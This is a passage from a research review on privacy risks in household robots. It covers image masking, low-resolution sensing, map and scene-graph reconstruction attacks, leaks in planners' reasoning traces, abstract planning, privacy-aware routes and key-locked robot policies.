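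The model has 250 million parameters, small enough for a phone or smart glasses. It shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, encodes it in patches and passes the result to a small language model. Mishra and colleagues trained it on 39,023 requests and rewrites that GPT-4 generated from 1,734 images. To score a rewrite, they had GPT-4 extract the user's intent from it and checked whether this matched the intent of the reference version. It matched in 56.5% of cases when the model had only the image and the request, and in 71.5% when it also had a caption and the text read from the image. A compressed version under 500 MB reached 67.6%. An untuned model with 7 billion parameters reached 61.2% when it also had the caption and text.

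The best version still changed the apparent intent of more than a quarter of requests. Performance in a new home could be worse, because the dataset's counts imply that over 90% of the test images also appear in the training set, and the pictures show things like products, landmarks and business cards, not bedrooms. Shrinking the image also blurs small print, which is a serious weakness when the task is to tell two packets of tablets apart.

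Mishra and colleagues did not measure what private information the rewritten text reveals. The text improves privacy by leaving out the sleeping partner and the open wardrobe, but it must still name the subject of the question. If the resident holds up a packet and asks "How many of these can I take?", a successful rewrite names the drug, which discloses the private fact directly even without the image.

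*Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (Zaree, Malayil and colleagues, 2026) presents QGVM, a method that blacks out the parts of an image that the user's question does not need. For example, it leaves a name badge visible if the user asks to read it but hides it if the user asks about the wearer's jacket. An attacker could re-identify 98.9% of the faces that were irrelevant to the question when given whole images, and 4.5% when given QGVM's images. QGVM was less reliable at deciding what a question needs. On pairs of questions where only one required the sensitive detail, it correctly showed the detail for one and hid it for the other 69.6% of the time.

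### When the planner needs the hidden fact

Suppose the resident says "Put my new insulin pens away." Unopened insulin belongs in the fridge. If the planner instead receives "put object A away," it has no reason to choose the fridge over a drawer, and "put the medicine away" suggests the bathroom cabinet. In both cases the robot puts the pens away but may ruin the insulin.

The software could send the relevant property instead of the object's name, for example "object A must stay cold". *PlanTwin* (2026) does something similar for software agents, giving the cloud planner only each object's rough role and possible uses. But properties can also reveal private information. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that write to hotels, colleagues and other outsiders on a user's behalf. One clue to diabetes in the assistants' replies was a request for a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive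 medication.

When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive trait, but another model's first guess still identified it from at least one of five replies in 21.0% of cases, after subtracting the rate for users without the trait. Deleting the condition's name from the assistant's notes only lowered the rate to 20.6%. These percentages don't apply to a robot's provider, which reads prompts, because the outsiders in this test read finished messages. The mechanism still applies, since the supplies and storage needs that make the notes useful also point to the condition.

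Wang, Li and colleagues concede that PriCon does not suit questions about a particular medication and suggest a local knowledge base instead, which is simpler. A robot that stores the rule "insulin goes in the fridge" doesn't have to send anyone a question about insulin.

### "Organize the desk"

Fan and colleagues give an example of an instruction with nothing to sanitize. "Organize the desk" contains no name and implies almost nothing about the person who said it. But a cloud model has to know what is on the desk to plan the job, so the robot sends it a picture or a list, which might reveal a bank statement, a final reminder from a lender and a passport.

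Sending only what the task requires does not help much here, because the task concerns everything on the desk. Zaree and colleagues assume that sensitive content may go to the cloud if the question needs it, and their software leaves the background visible when a question is about the whole scene. Placeholders fail because a planner can't separate bills from birthday cards if both are called "object A". The robot could label them all "papers" on board and ask only where papers should go. The provider would then learn very little, but the robot would probably put all the papers in one pile.

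## What perception data reveal after the images are removed

A robot that needs help with a cluttered desk has to send its planner either a picture or a description. Most work on robot privacy has tried to make the picture safe, by hiding parts of it or by recording it so coarsely that faces and documents disappear. But attackers have recovered room types, object categories and sometimes the original picture from seemingly harmless descriptions, such as maps, lists of objects and boxes that mark obstacles.

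### Hiding parts of the picture

Blurring is the most familiar way to hide a face, but it is one of the weakest. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and software can largely undo the averaging. *Privacy Blur* (2025) shows that this works approximately even on images blurred with standard libraries, where rounding loses a little information. Coarse pixelation is safer because many different faces produce the same few squares, and cropping removes a region altogether. But someone who can't restore a picture may still recognise what it shows. *Privacy Blur* describes earlier work in which a classifier identified letters and digits in pixelated documents, though the squares were mostly finer than those in *Privacy Blur*'s own tests.

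Hiding a face also requires software that finds the face in every frame. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, cite a press report about a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet, in a case where screenshots ended up on Facebook. Their own system, PCVS, lets the user write a rule for what the video may show. For a robot that carries objects and cleans in a private home, the rule was

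$$\Phi = \Box\,(\neg\,\text{laptop} \wedge \neg\,\text{medication} \wedge \neg\,\text{person}).$$

The box means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". For each frame, an object detector outputs a confidence score for the presence of each listed item. PCVS then applies conformal prediction, a calibration method that uses the detector's errors on labelled example images to set a lower bound on the chance that a new detection is correct. If the guarantee for the video so far falls below the user's chosen threshold, PCVS blurs or blacks out objects and checks again.

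The guarantee after frame $k$ is

$$G_k = G_{k-1} \times q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the lower bound on the probability that frame $k$ obeys the rule. If the earlier frames have a guarantee of 0.8 and the new one has 0.7, the video drops to 0.56. The household demonstration ended with a guarantee of 0.81 and a set of outdoor driving tasks with 0.84. So the household figure still allows a 19% chance that some frame showed an item it should have hidden.

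Long recordings are hard to protect because the bounds for individual frames, each below one, are multiplied together. A ten-minute errand recorded at six frames per second produces 3,600 frames, so the average bound per frame would need to be about 0.99994 for the product to be 0.81.

In tests, PCVS concealed an average of 97% of the people in videos of 10 to 200 frames, and 94% of the listed objects when the rules were more complex, but Choi and colleagues assembled these videos from unrelated still photographs. In real driving scenes, the success rate for licence plates stayed above 80%. Processing a frame for one type of object took 69 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 159 on an ordinary processor, or about 14 and 6 frames per second. Detection time grew in proportion to the number of object types, so the household rule, which has three, would run at roughly 5 and 2 frames per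 second.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration images resemble the robot's surroundings. A detector that has never seen a weekly pill organiser may miss it with high confidence. The guarantee also covers only whether the software hid an object, so PCVS should black objects out instead of blurring them. In the tablets errand, a rule against showing medication would hide the packet from any remote planner meant to help find it.

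### Recording less detail

In *Privacy Risks of Robot Vision*, Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2025) surveyed 62 people, with an average age of 27, about robots in private spaces. Of these, 66% would not let a robot scan everything clearly. Ordinary colour images could violate their privacy, according to 77%, while 67% thought depth images, which record only distances, would preserve it. Just over half (52%) thought the same of semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with the type of object it belongs to. Most preferred low-resolution capture to a sharp image that software blurs afterwards.

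The participants also saw a face and an identity card at six resolutions, from 384×384 pixels down to 8×8. For basic protection, the most popular choice was 32×32, with 29% of answers for one picture and 39% for the other. For a full guarantee, it was 16×16, with 27% and 29%. No option received a majority, although the paper's summary refers to majorities. But support for these limits is probably higher than these percentages, because anyone content with 64×64 should also accept 32×32.

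These answers came from pictures taken at a fixed distance, but a robot moves. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study, in which 149 people saw frames from a real robot as it approached a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat. For each distance, they chose the highest resolution at which the picture contained no private information, and the highest at which it contained some but nobody could recognise it. The researchers also put similar questions to a vision-language model.

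| Distance | Usual limit for "contains nothing private" | Usual limit for "not recognisable" | 32×32 pictures in which the model found nothing private | 32×32 pictures in which the model found nothing recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | 32×32 | 32×32 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9–1.2 m | 16×16 | 32×32 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.3–0.45 m | 16×16 or 8×8 | 16×16 | 10% | 40% |

A resolution that hides a passport across the room may therefore expose it at arm's length. Huang, Pan and colleagues propose that the robot lower its resolution as it approaches, by an amount the user sets. This suits a robot driving past a desk better than one on the tablets errand, which needs the most detail at arm's length to tell one packet from another. The participants were mostly young adults viewing still pictures online. Their opinions show what people find acceptable, which may differ from what an attacker can extract.

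Software can extract a lot from an image that looks to a person like a few coloured squares. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025) describes a network that turns a 16×16 colour image into a 384×384 segmentation, which a real robot used to find named objects. The paper offers no formal privacy guarantee. The tiny image may well hide who is in the room, but the segmentation still outlines and labels the bed. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) adds a detailed depth image to supply the shapes that are lost in such a small colour image. This helps privacy only if the survey respondents were right that depth images are safe.

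### What shapes and object lists reveal

Fan and colleagues also rely on depth data. At their strictest privacy level, a robot in a bathroom may switch off its cameras and navigate by sparse depth maps or by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. They classify LiDAR as "non-reconstructable", meaning that nobody can turn its output back into a picture, but an attacker can recognise a bathroom without one.

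*RoboShape* (Baser, Sozen and colleagues, 2026) showed that simple classifiers can identify a room's type from numerical summaries of its scan. The study used three collections of real indoor scans. An existing network, Sonata, divided each scan's point cloud into small cubes and summarised each cube as 512 numbers, a form in which a robot might share the scan with a cloud service or other robots. On the unprotected summaries, the classifiers achieved an AUROC of at least 0.989. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of the right type above a random example of another type, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

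RoboShape adds a small layer that compresses each summary $x$ into 64 numbers, $z$. In the experiments, training maximised

$$\lambda\, I(z; L) - \mu\, I(z; S).$$

Here $L$ is the type of furniture, $S$ is the type of room, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between usefulness and privacy.

| Scans | Furniture score, before → after | Room-type score, before → after |
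|---|---|---|
| ScanNet (single rooms) | 0.990 → 0.978 | 1.000 → 0.607 |
| Matterport3D (whole buildings) | 0.980 → 0.922 | 0.999 → 0.483 |
| ARKitScenes (mobile scans) | 0.967 → 0.961 | 0.989 → 0.659 |

This is a large improvement. Random noise did far worse, with room-type scores between 0.852 and 0.930. The weakest result came from ARKitScenes, whose noisy, partial scans most resemble what a moving robot records. With the compressed summaries, a simulated agent that had to drive to a wall reached only about 69% of the training success it had with the full ones.

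A bigger weakness is that the summaries still identify furniture, which an attacker can use to identify rooms. *Intelligent Spatial Perception by Building Hierarchical 3D Scene Graphs for Indoor Scenarios* (2025) uses a language model to name each room from a list of its objects. The model makes mistakes, particularly in rooms with several uses, but an attacker could recognise a bedroom from a bed, a wardrobe and a bedside table without it. Baser and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract the furniture from the summaries and then infer the room. However, they trained an agent to behave differently in bedrooms, and its average successes fell from about 52 to 19 when it had only the protected summaries. This suggests the attack would take some effort, though a navigation agent is a poor substitute for a determined attacker.

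Many planners based on language models receive the object list anyway, as a scene graph, which is a layered map of rooms, places and objects. In *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), each object has an identifier, a type, a position and a parent place, and the language model queries the graph like a database. A planner with this access could look up everything on the bedside table. A scene description in *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026) lists a social security card in a living room alongside a plant and a CD, which is direct disclosure without any image. *GraphWrit3R* (2026), which produces scene graphs from indoor scans, warns that these graphs may reveal room layouts, who owns which objects and patterns of activity.

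### Recovering a room from the map a robot navigates by

Many systems locate a robot by matching its camera's view against a stored map of 3D points. Each point has a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises how that spot looks. A neural network can turn the points and descriptors back into a detailed picture of the room, so deleting the original photographs does not keep the room's appearance private.

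*Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization* (2019) proposed hiding each point in the map by replacing it with a line that passes through it in a random direction. Software can still work out a camera's position from the lines, but the original point could be anywhere along its line, and to a person the map looks like a tangle.

Two years later, Chelani, Kahl and Sattler (2021) recovered the points in *How Privacy-Preserving are Line Clouds?*. A single line doesn't reveal where its point lies, but the points in a room sit on surfaces such as walls and tables, so most have close neighbours. Given the random lines through two neighbouring points, an attacker can find the spot on the first line that is nearest to the second line. In nearly 80% of simulated cases, that spot was closer to the first point's true position than the neighbouring point was. Fifty neighbours give the attacker fifty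 estimates along the line, which tend to cluster around the true position.

The attacker does not know at first which lines belong to neighbouring points, so the method starts with lines that pass close to each other, estimates the points, uses the estimates to choose better neighbours and repeats. In 12 indoor scenes, the median error was 1 to 3 centimetres. The recovered points showed a kitchen sink, round burner plates and the chequered pattern of some bed linen. Pictures generated from other recovered maps showed cushions and shoes.

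The attack produced no meaningful pictures when the map kept 5% of the lines or fewer. The 2019 system could still locate a camera with 5 to 10% of the lines, so a very sparse map might have allowed this while hiding the room, at least from this attack. But the 2019 paper had identified another weakness. If someone obtains two copies of a map that use different random lines, the two lines for each point cross at the point itself, so the copies together would expose the room even if each one hid it perfectly.

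Other researchers tried hiding the points with planes, swapped coordinates or lines through pairs of points. *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information* (Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues, 2024) defeated all the existing schemes of this type with one method. The method requires a rough estimate of which hidden points are neighbours. A trained network can estimate this from the descriptors, which the map must include to be useful. One of the schemes divides the points among three servers so that no server has the whole map. The attack on this scheme assumes access to all three, which Chelani and colleagues consider realistic because a service needs all three to calculate a camera's full position and orientation.

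Some maps consist of a neural network, rather than a list of points, that predicts the position of every pixel in a new photograph. In 2024, Chelani and colleagues reported that people still called such maps inherently private. *Seeing Through the Weights* (2026) recovered the shape of a scene, and then pictures of it, from such a network by feeding the network photographs of unrelated rooms, so the attacker needed no image of the target room.

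*Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation* (2026) reports no known attack on recent methods that alter the descriptors instead of the points. It also argues that segmentation images are hard to turn back into photographs, since many different rooms would produce the same outlines. The outlines hide what a bedroom looks like but still show where the bed is. Given how earlier schemes fared, the lack of a known attack is weak grounds for storing a map of someone's home indefinitely.

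### What an attacker learns from a task-specific export

An attacker may be able to infer a private fact without reconstructing the scene. Xu and Ayday tested how much an attacker could infer from the limited data that a robot sends out for a particular task. Their framework, Task-Functional Perception Distillation, gives the robot's own software full access to the perception data, then builds a separate export for each task. The software can export an item of information, replace it with a substitute computed from it, or leave it out. For the tablets errand, it could run the search for the packet on board and export only the area where the packet lies.

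The attacker reads the complete export and understands its format, but has no images and none of the labels that stay on the robot.

Xu and Ayday describe an export $R$ for a task $\tau$ by a profile with three parts:

$$\Phi_\tau(R) = \big(U_\tau(R),\; E_\tau(R),\; \mathbf{L}_\tau(R)\big).$$

$U$ is how well the robot performs the task with the export, and $E$ is the set of private fields that the export states outright. $\mathbf{L}$ lists the attacker's score for each private fact, which measures residual inference. The scores stay separate because a change to the export can lower one and raise another. An export with no private fields can still support inference:

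$$E_\tau(R) = \varnothing \;\not\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{L}_\tau(R) = \mathbf{0}.$$

The main experiment used 120 simulated household scenes from AI2-THOR, a standard test environment. Xu and Ayday trained the attackers, which were conventional classifiers such as random forests, on 80 scenes and chose the best ones on another 20. They then tested these attackers, without further changes, on the last 20.

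Most of the results are macro-F1 scores. For a single class, such as bedrooms, let $P$ be the share of the attacker's "bedroom" answers that are right, and $R$ the share of actual bedrooms that the attacker finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of $F_1$ over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The baseline is an attacker who ignores the export and always gives the most common answer in the training data. With four equally common types of room, this attacker scores 0.4 on one type and 0 on the others, which averages 0.100. For whether a scene contains a privacy-sensitive object, the baseline is 0.444, which implies that the 20 test scenes split 16 to 4.

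#### Maps for navigation

None of the three navigation exports names any objects. The metric map gives the true coordinates of the free floor. The normalised map rescales those coordinates, which removes the room's real size and position. The topological map has no coordinates and records only which spots are connected. In 1,000 simulated trips, the robot succeeded every time with all three. The mean path ratio, which compares the routes with those on the original map, was 0.898 for all three.

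In the linkability test, the attacker received an altered copy of an export, with 30% of some features missing and 10% noise in the numbers, and had to match it to one of the 20 originals.

| Export | Copies matched to the right scene | Room type (macro-F1) | Private object present (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.970 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| Normalised | 0.532 | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Topological | 0.782 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
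| Chance or baseline | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

The metric map's extra detail helped the attacker a great deal without helping the robot. The topological map contains the least explicit information but was easier to match than the normalised map, probably because the pattern of connections is itself distinctive.

A weaker test would have made the metric map look safe. An attacker who used only part of the export scored 0.405 on private objects, below the baseline, but one who used the whole layout scored 0.928, which, with a 16-to-4 split, means one wrong answer in 20 scenes. Xu and Ayday checked 33 combinations of export and attack and found that 26 of the original attacks had used only part of the available data. A low score may therefore reflect a poor attack, so developers who report a low score should also report which data the attacker used.

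Xu and Ayday repeated the navigation test on 120 houses from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes. The robot again performed equally well with all three maps. Linkability was 1.000 for the metric map, 0.573 for the normalised map and 0.497 for the topological map. The metric map was again much easier to link than the other two, whose order reversed. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so they cannot be reliably ranked. ProcTHOR runs on the same simulation engine as AI2-THOR, and nobody has yet confirmed either result on a physical robot.

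These figures do not measure the chance of recognising a home on a later visit, when a chair may have moved or a door may be closed. The set also contained only 20 scenes, while a cloud provider may have thousands of customers.

#### Boxes for avoiding collisions

To avoid furniture, a robot needs to know how much space each obstacle takes up but not what it is. The exact export gives the centre and dimensions of a box around each object, with no labels. The attacker used these boxes to identify the objects from about 90 categories and scored 0.704, against a baseline of 0.0016. In a separate synthetic test where every type of object had a fixed size, the attacker identified every object.

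The coarser export rounds every measurement to one decimal place, or about ten centimetres. A packet of tablets measuring 12 by 7 by 2 centimetres would become a flat square, much like a phone or a notebook. Rounding reduced the object score to 0.556, but the F1 score for detecting collisions also fell, from 1.000 to 0.950. A robot that misjudges collisions in a home can hurt someone, so this is a serious drawback for a partial improvement.

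The attacker identified every room type from the boxes, both with and without rounding. The score for private objects rose from 0.844 (interval 0.474 to 1.000) without rounding to 0.928 (0.722 to 1.000) with it. The attacker made two errors in the first case and one in the second, a difference too small to show that rounding makes private objects easier to detect.

#### References to a target

In the last task, the robot had to reach a particular object. The export referred to the target by its name, its coordinates, its region, an anonymous number or a point on the planning map. The robot succeeded in 99.5% of attempts with every version.

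When the export named the target, the attacker scored 1.000 on its category. Replacing the name with a region cut the score to 0.077, and the other substitutes cut it to between 0.053 and 0.094. All these scores were above the baseline of 0.005, but replacing the name still gave by far the best result in the study, since it did not reduce performance. This approach suits the tablets errand well until the robot has to pick up the packet, which may require the object's exact position and orientation.

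The attacker scored 0.644 on room type and 0.913 on private objects with all five versions. It could read both facts from the floor layout, which the robot's planner needed however the export referred to the target. The 0.644 may understate the leak, because a simpler attack on the export with the named target reached 0.796 on the same test scenes. Xu and Ayday reported the lower figure because they had committed to using the attacker that did best on the validation scenes.

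A robot that fetches tablets would need a floor map to drive, bounding boxes to avoid the chair, and a reference to the tablet packet. The study scored each of these tasks separately, but an attacker who received all three exports could locate the target region among the boxes and look for a small, flat box.

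## What plans, trajectories and robot policies reveal

A robot produces more data when it acts on a map and a command. A planning model generates text, the robot follows a route, and a manufacturer may later use records of both to train the model that controls the robot's movements. The text, the route and the trained model can each reveal private facts that the robot's software has already removed from the map or the command.

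### The planner's text

As with the insulin pens, a planner may need a private fact to plan well. In the tablets errand, a planner with information about the resident's tremor can make the robot hold the packet until the resident has a firm grip, for up to 30 seconds. Without that information, the robot may let go too early. But someone who reads the plan might guess at a tremor from the long wait at the handover, even if the plan mentions neither the medicine nor the diagnosis.

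Many models write out their reasoning before a plan, and this reasoning can include such private facts explicitly, for example when the model works out what "tablets" means. If the reasoning is logged, replacing the tablets with "object 14" in the plan does little to protect privacy.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' reasoning traces contain private data. They gave eight reasoning models the profiles of invented people, with items such as age and health conditions, and asked whether to share one item in a situation such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real data. The models still used real data in 19% to 78% of their reasoning traces, and none used a placeholder in more than about 5%. In most of the leaks, the model simply wrote down the item it was asked about, such as the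 user's age, and then considered whether to share it.

When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 175, the models' answers became about 10 percentage points more private, but the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed the increase in the traces.

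The reasoning doesn't always stay hidden from users either. On average, about 5.5% of answers included some of it by accident. In 24.7% of cases, a prompt that asked the models to repeat their reasoning extracted at least one private item that a similar attack on their instructions had missed. Replacing the private data in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer made answers about 3 points more private but 8 points less useful. The study covered only models with published weights because many commercial services hide the raw reasoning from users, though the companies that run those services can still store it.

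Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) found in *Safer Reasoning Traces* that asking six model families to work step by step raised the average leakage of personal details from 52.3% to 86.3%. These figures overstate the risk in ordinary planning, because the prompts asked for the details outright, despite a policy against repeating them. But they show that asking for reasoning can easily weaken such a policy. None of the four types of filter tested was best at catching leaks in every model.

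A more relevant case for robots is a model that infers a secret from several harmless pieces of data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested this with software agents that combine results from several tools. Turning on reasoning in four models reduced the leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. But some reasoning traces stated a sensitive conclusion that the answer left out, so anyone with access to the logs could read a fact that no single source contained.

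Developers can train or instruct a model to keep private data out of its reasoning. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions helped the strongest models most, while weaker models needed extra training. A planner small enough to run on a robot would probably need that training. Keeping private data out of the reasoning mainly protects against people who read the logs, since a cloud provider also receives the prompt, where the data may still appear. All four studies tested language models or software agents, so their percentages do not apply directly to robots.

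### Planning with an abstract copy

A stricter approach keeps the private context out of the prompt. *PlanTwin* does this for software agents that work on code, documents and databases. Its evaluation did not include a robot, so the household examples below are only illustrations.

Software on the user's own machine first turns the real environment into an abstract graph, in four steps:

1. It gives each object a type, a rough role and a list of possible uses.
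2. It removes names, addresses, passwords and other identifiers.
3. It replaces exact values with broad ones, such as "small" for a size or "recent" for a date.
4. It writes the result in a fixed format that has no room for free text.

The objects become anonymous nodes, and links between them represent relations such as dependency. In a home, the packet of tablets might become "artifact 14, small container, restricted, recently used, can be fetched".

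The cloud planner can only choose from a list of operations, which *PlanTwin* calls capabilities, and cannot open an object itself. Capabilities that are too broad, such as "process the project", leave the planner little to contribute, while ones that are too narrow, such as "read line 42", let it extract the contents piece by piece. For the errand, "fetch artifact 14" would be a better capability than "read the label".

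A local program, the gatekeeper, checks each step of the returned plan. It rejects operations that the rules do not allow for that object and asks a person to approve risky ones. It then carries out the step on the real data and removes private details from the result before the planner sees it.

The gatekeeper also keeps a privacy budget for each object $o$. If $\Delta_t(o)$ is the cost of what the planner newly learns about the object in round $t$, the total after $T$ rounds must stay within a limit $\tau(o)$:

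$$B(o) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t(o) \leq \tau(o).$$

Revealing an object's type adds 0.5 to a running total, revealing its role adds 2, and revealing each link to another object adds 3. Sending the same information again adds nothing. The gatekeeper rejects any step that would push the total over the limit.

The design has two formal goals. Under $(k,\delta)$-anonymity, an attacker who reads everything the planner received can identify the real object with a probability of at most

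$$\frac{1}{k} + \delta,$$

where $k$ is the number of objects that look alike and $\delta$ allows for what the attacker already knows. With $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 15%. The other goal, $\varepsilon$-unlinkability, concerns an attacker who compares two sessions and guesses whether the same object appears in both. The attacker may answer "same" at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often when the object is the same as when it is different.

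The proof of unlinkability does not cover the prototype's budget settings. It assumes that revealing a field reduces the budget by at least the natural logarithm of the number of values the field could take. With only two types of object, revealing the type would have to reduce the budget by at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but the prototype reduces it by 0.5. *PlanTwin* fairly describes the budget as a practical rule and not as a full guarantee.

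The evaluation used 60 invented tasks and four cloud planners. It measured plan quality with an F1 score that compares the operations in the approved plan with the expected ones.

| What the cloud planner receives | Plan quality across the four planners | Sensitive items withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80–0.84 | 0% |
| Text with recognised identifiers removed | 0.79–0.89 | 83.5% |
| Abstract graph | 0.69–0.81 | 100% |
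| Nothing (best of six local models) | 0.57 | 100% |

Three of the four planners scored about 0.8 with the abstract graph, which is a good result. The format has no free text in which a password could appear, so the 100% is less impressive. It also covers only direct disclosure, not private information that can still be inferred.

A separate test did measure inference, by having an attacker try to match an abstract object to one of 15 candidate files. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases by guessing, 33.5% when given the object's type, 78.6% with its type and role, and 94.1% with every field. These results are without the budget, so privacy depends heavily on it. The evaluation did not repeat the test with the budget on, so the budget's effect on re-identification is unmeasured.

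The budget could also run out quickly in a home, where a robot handles the same cups, tablets and doors every day. When the budgets carried over from task to task, average plan quality hardly changed (0.773 to 0.767), but it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding tasks, which used the same objects repeatedly.

### Routes and routines

A trajectory is a list of positions with times. After a few weeks, the positions cover much of the floor the robot can reach, so they form a rough floor plan even if the robot never exports its map. The times show how people use the rooms. If a robot that lights the way to the bathroom starts making three trips a night instead of one, the resident may be ill. If it stops visiting the second bedroom, someone may have moved out.

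These inferences are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested how accurately an observer can infer an illness from a household robot's routes. The closest evidence in the review by Gong and colleagues is that researchers have inferred household routines from a robot vacuum's network traffic.

A robot can avoid sensitive places if its planner adds a penalty to them on a cost map. The planner divides the floor into cells and looks for the path $p$ with the lowest total cost:

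$$J(p) = \sum_{x \in p} \big(1 + \lambda\, r(x,t)\big).$$

Each cell $x$ that the robot enters adds one move plus a penalty to the route's total. The value $r(x,t)$ is how sensitive the cell is at time $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how long a detour the robot should take for privacy.

*PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024) uses a vision-language model to evaluate whole routes instead of relying on penalties that someone has to choose. The system lists the possible routes through a building's hallways, plots the shortest ones in detail and draws each on an overhead map. GPT-4 Turbo then receives the maps with an instruction, such as to take a classified file to the HR office, and picks the most private route. The system queries the model five times and uses the most common answer.

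Yu and colleagues compared these routes with the shortest ones for three trips in each of three scanned office buildings. Their risk score adds up a value for each cell on the route, and a higher value is supposed to mean a more crowded place.

| Building | Length, shortest → PANav | Risk score, shortest → PANav |
|---|---|---|
| Area 3 | 3,373 → 4,973 | 1,929 → 961 |
| Area 4 | 4,470 → 7,220 | 682 → 321 |
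| Area 5a | 5,884 → 8,880 | 2,391 → 1,565 |

The risk fell by 35% to 53%, and the routes became 47% to 62% longer. The paper's text gives the last risk score as 1,805, which would make the last reduction 24%. A wheeled robot followed a chosen route through a real office.

The risk score is a weak measure of privacy because it uses no data about where people were. It treats offices and conference rooms as obstacles and gives the highest values to cells farthest from any obstacle. It therefore rates the middle of an empty lobby as riskier than a spot just outside an occupied office. The shortest-path planner was also a weak baseline because it ignored privacy. A conventional planner that minimised the same score directly would, by definition, do at least as well on it.

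PANav is meant to hide a robot's errand from people in the building, but it doesn't protect against someone who reads the logs. It also exports data to GPT-4 Turbo, which in one test received a map of the building and an instruction to take medicine from an office to the bathroom.

### A detour that gives the secret away

Avoiding a room can also draw attention to it. In this small home, the robot drives from its dock to the kitchen at 13:30, 14:30 and 15:30 every day.

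| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Dock | Hall | Hall, outside the bedroom | Hall | Kitchen |
| **B** | Living room | Wall | Wall | Wall | Living room |
| **C** | Living room | Living room | Living room | Living room | Living room |

The direct route along row A takes 4 moves and passes the bedroom door at A3. The route through the living room takes 8. Suppose a nurse treats the resident in the bedroom between 14:00 and 15:00, and the household gives A3 a penalty of 6 moves during that hour. The direct route then counts as 10 moves, so the robot takes the longer one at 14:30 and the direct one at the other times.

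An observer with access to the trajectories has no view of the bedroom. Suppose the observer starts with a 10% belief that something sensitive happens there at 14:30 every day, and assumes that the robot would otherwise make this detour on 5% of days, because something blocks the hall. After one detour, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.69.$$

After a second detour at the same time the next day, it is about 0.98. The robot kept its camera away from the treatment, but its detours revealed when and where the treatment takes place. Someone who can read the cost map doesn't need the calculation, because the map marks the place and the hour.

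Random detours only slow the observer down. If the robot also took the long route on half of all other trips, the probability would be about 0.18 after one day but 0.78 after five. If the robot takes the long route on every trip, the route reveals nothing about the treatment, but the detour adds four moves each time.

### Floor plans and preferences in a trained policy

A policy, the trained model that chooses a robot's actions, can also contain private information about the place where it learned. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration in a simple simulation. An agent that had learned to reach a goal on one map followed the same route after the researchers removed all the obstacles. It had memorised the route, so its actions still showed where the obstacles had been.

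The researchers then tried to recover 20 floor plans, each a 7-by-7 grid, from agents trained on them. The attacker could submit any sensor reading to a policy and see the resulting action, but could not inspect the policy's weights. The attacker also knew the goal's location, the reward rules and some facts about the buildings, such as that walls were one cell thick. The attack generated random floor plans, trained a policy on each and compared its actions with those of the target. It then combined and altered the best-matching plans and repeated the process.

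The attack recovered 95.83% of the cells, missing about two per map, when the policy output a probability for every possible action, and 89.55% when it output only its chosen action. Random search reached 69% and 61% respectively, so a good part of each map was easy to guess. Pan and colleagues expect policies that work in many environments to leak much less, because they have less need to memorise any one of them. By that reasoning, a general VLA model reveals little about any single home until someone trains it further in that home.

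Some manufacturers may want to keep the recordings in the home and collect only the numerical updates from training. This is safer than uploading the recordings, but the updates can also leak private information. *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (2023) used them to reconstruct depth images, coordinates and recognisable camera images.

A policy tuned to one person exposes that person's preferences to anyone who can run it, even if the training data is secure. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) proposes a remedy called PRoP, which produces the personal behaviour only when the user supplies a key, such as a password.

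A small network turns the key into a list of multipliers, $\delta_i$, for layer $i$ of the policy. The layer then computes

$$z_{i+1} = f\big(W_i\, \mathrm{diag}(\delta_i)\, z_i + b_i\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the layer's input, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are its trained weights, and $f$ is a fixed function. The key therefore strengthens or weakens each number that enters the layer. In training, the correct key has to produce the personal behaviour, while random keys, keys that are almost right and no key at all have to produce the general behaviour.

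In simulations, PRoP leaked less than two comparison designs when a key had one wrong bit. One network could serve about 16 users before its performance declined, though this test used handwritten digits, not robot tasks. In a study with 12 people, a robot arm assembled sandwiches to each person's order. PRoP did better on average, but its advantage in personalisation was not significant against every alternative, and it leaked significantly less than only one of the two comparison designs.

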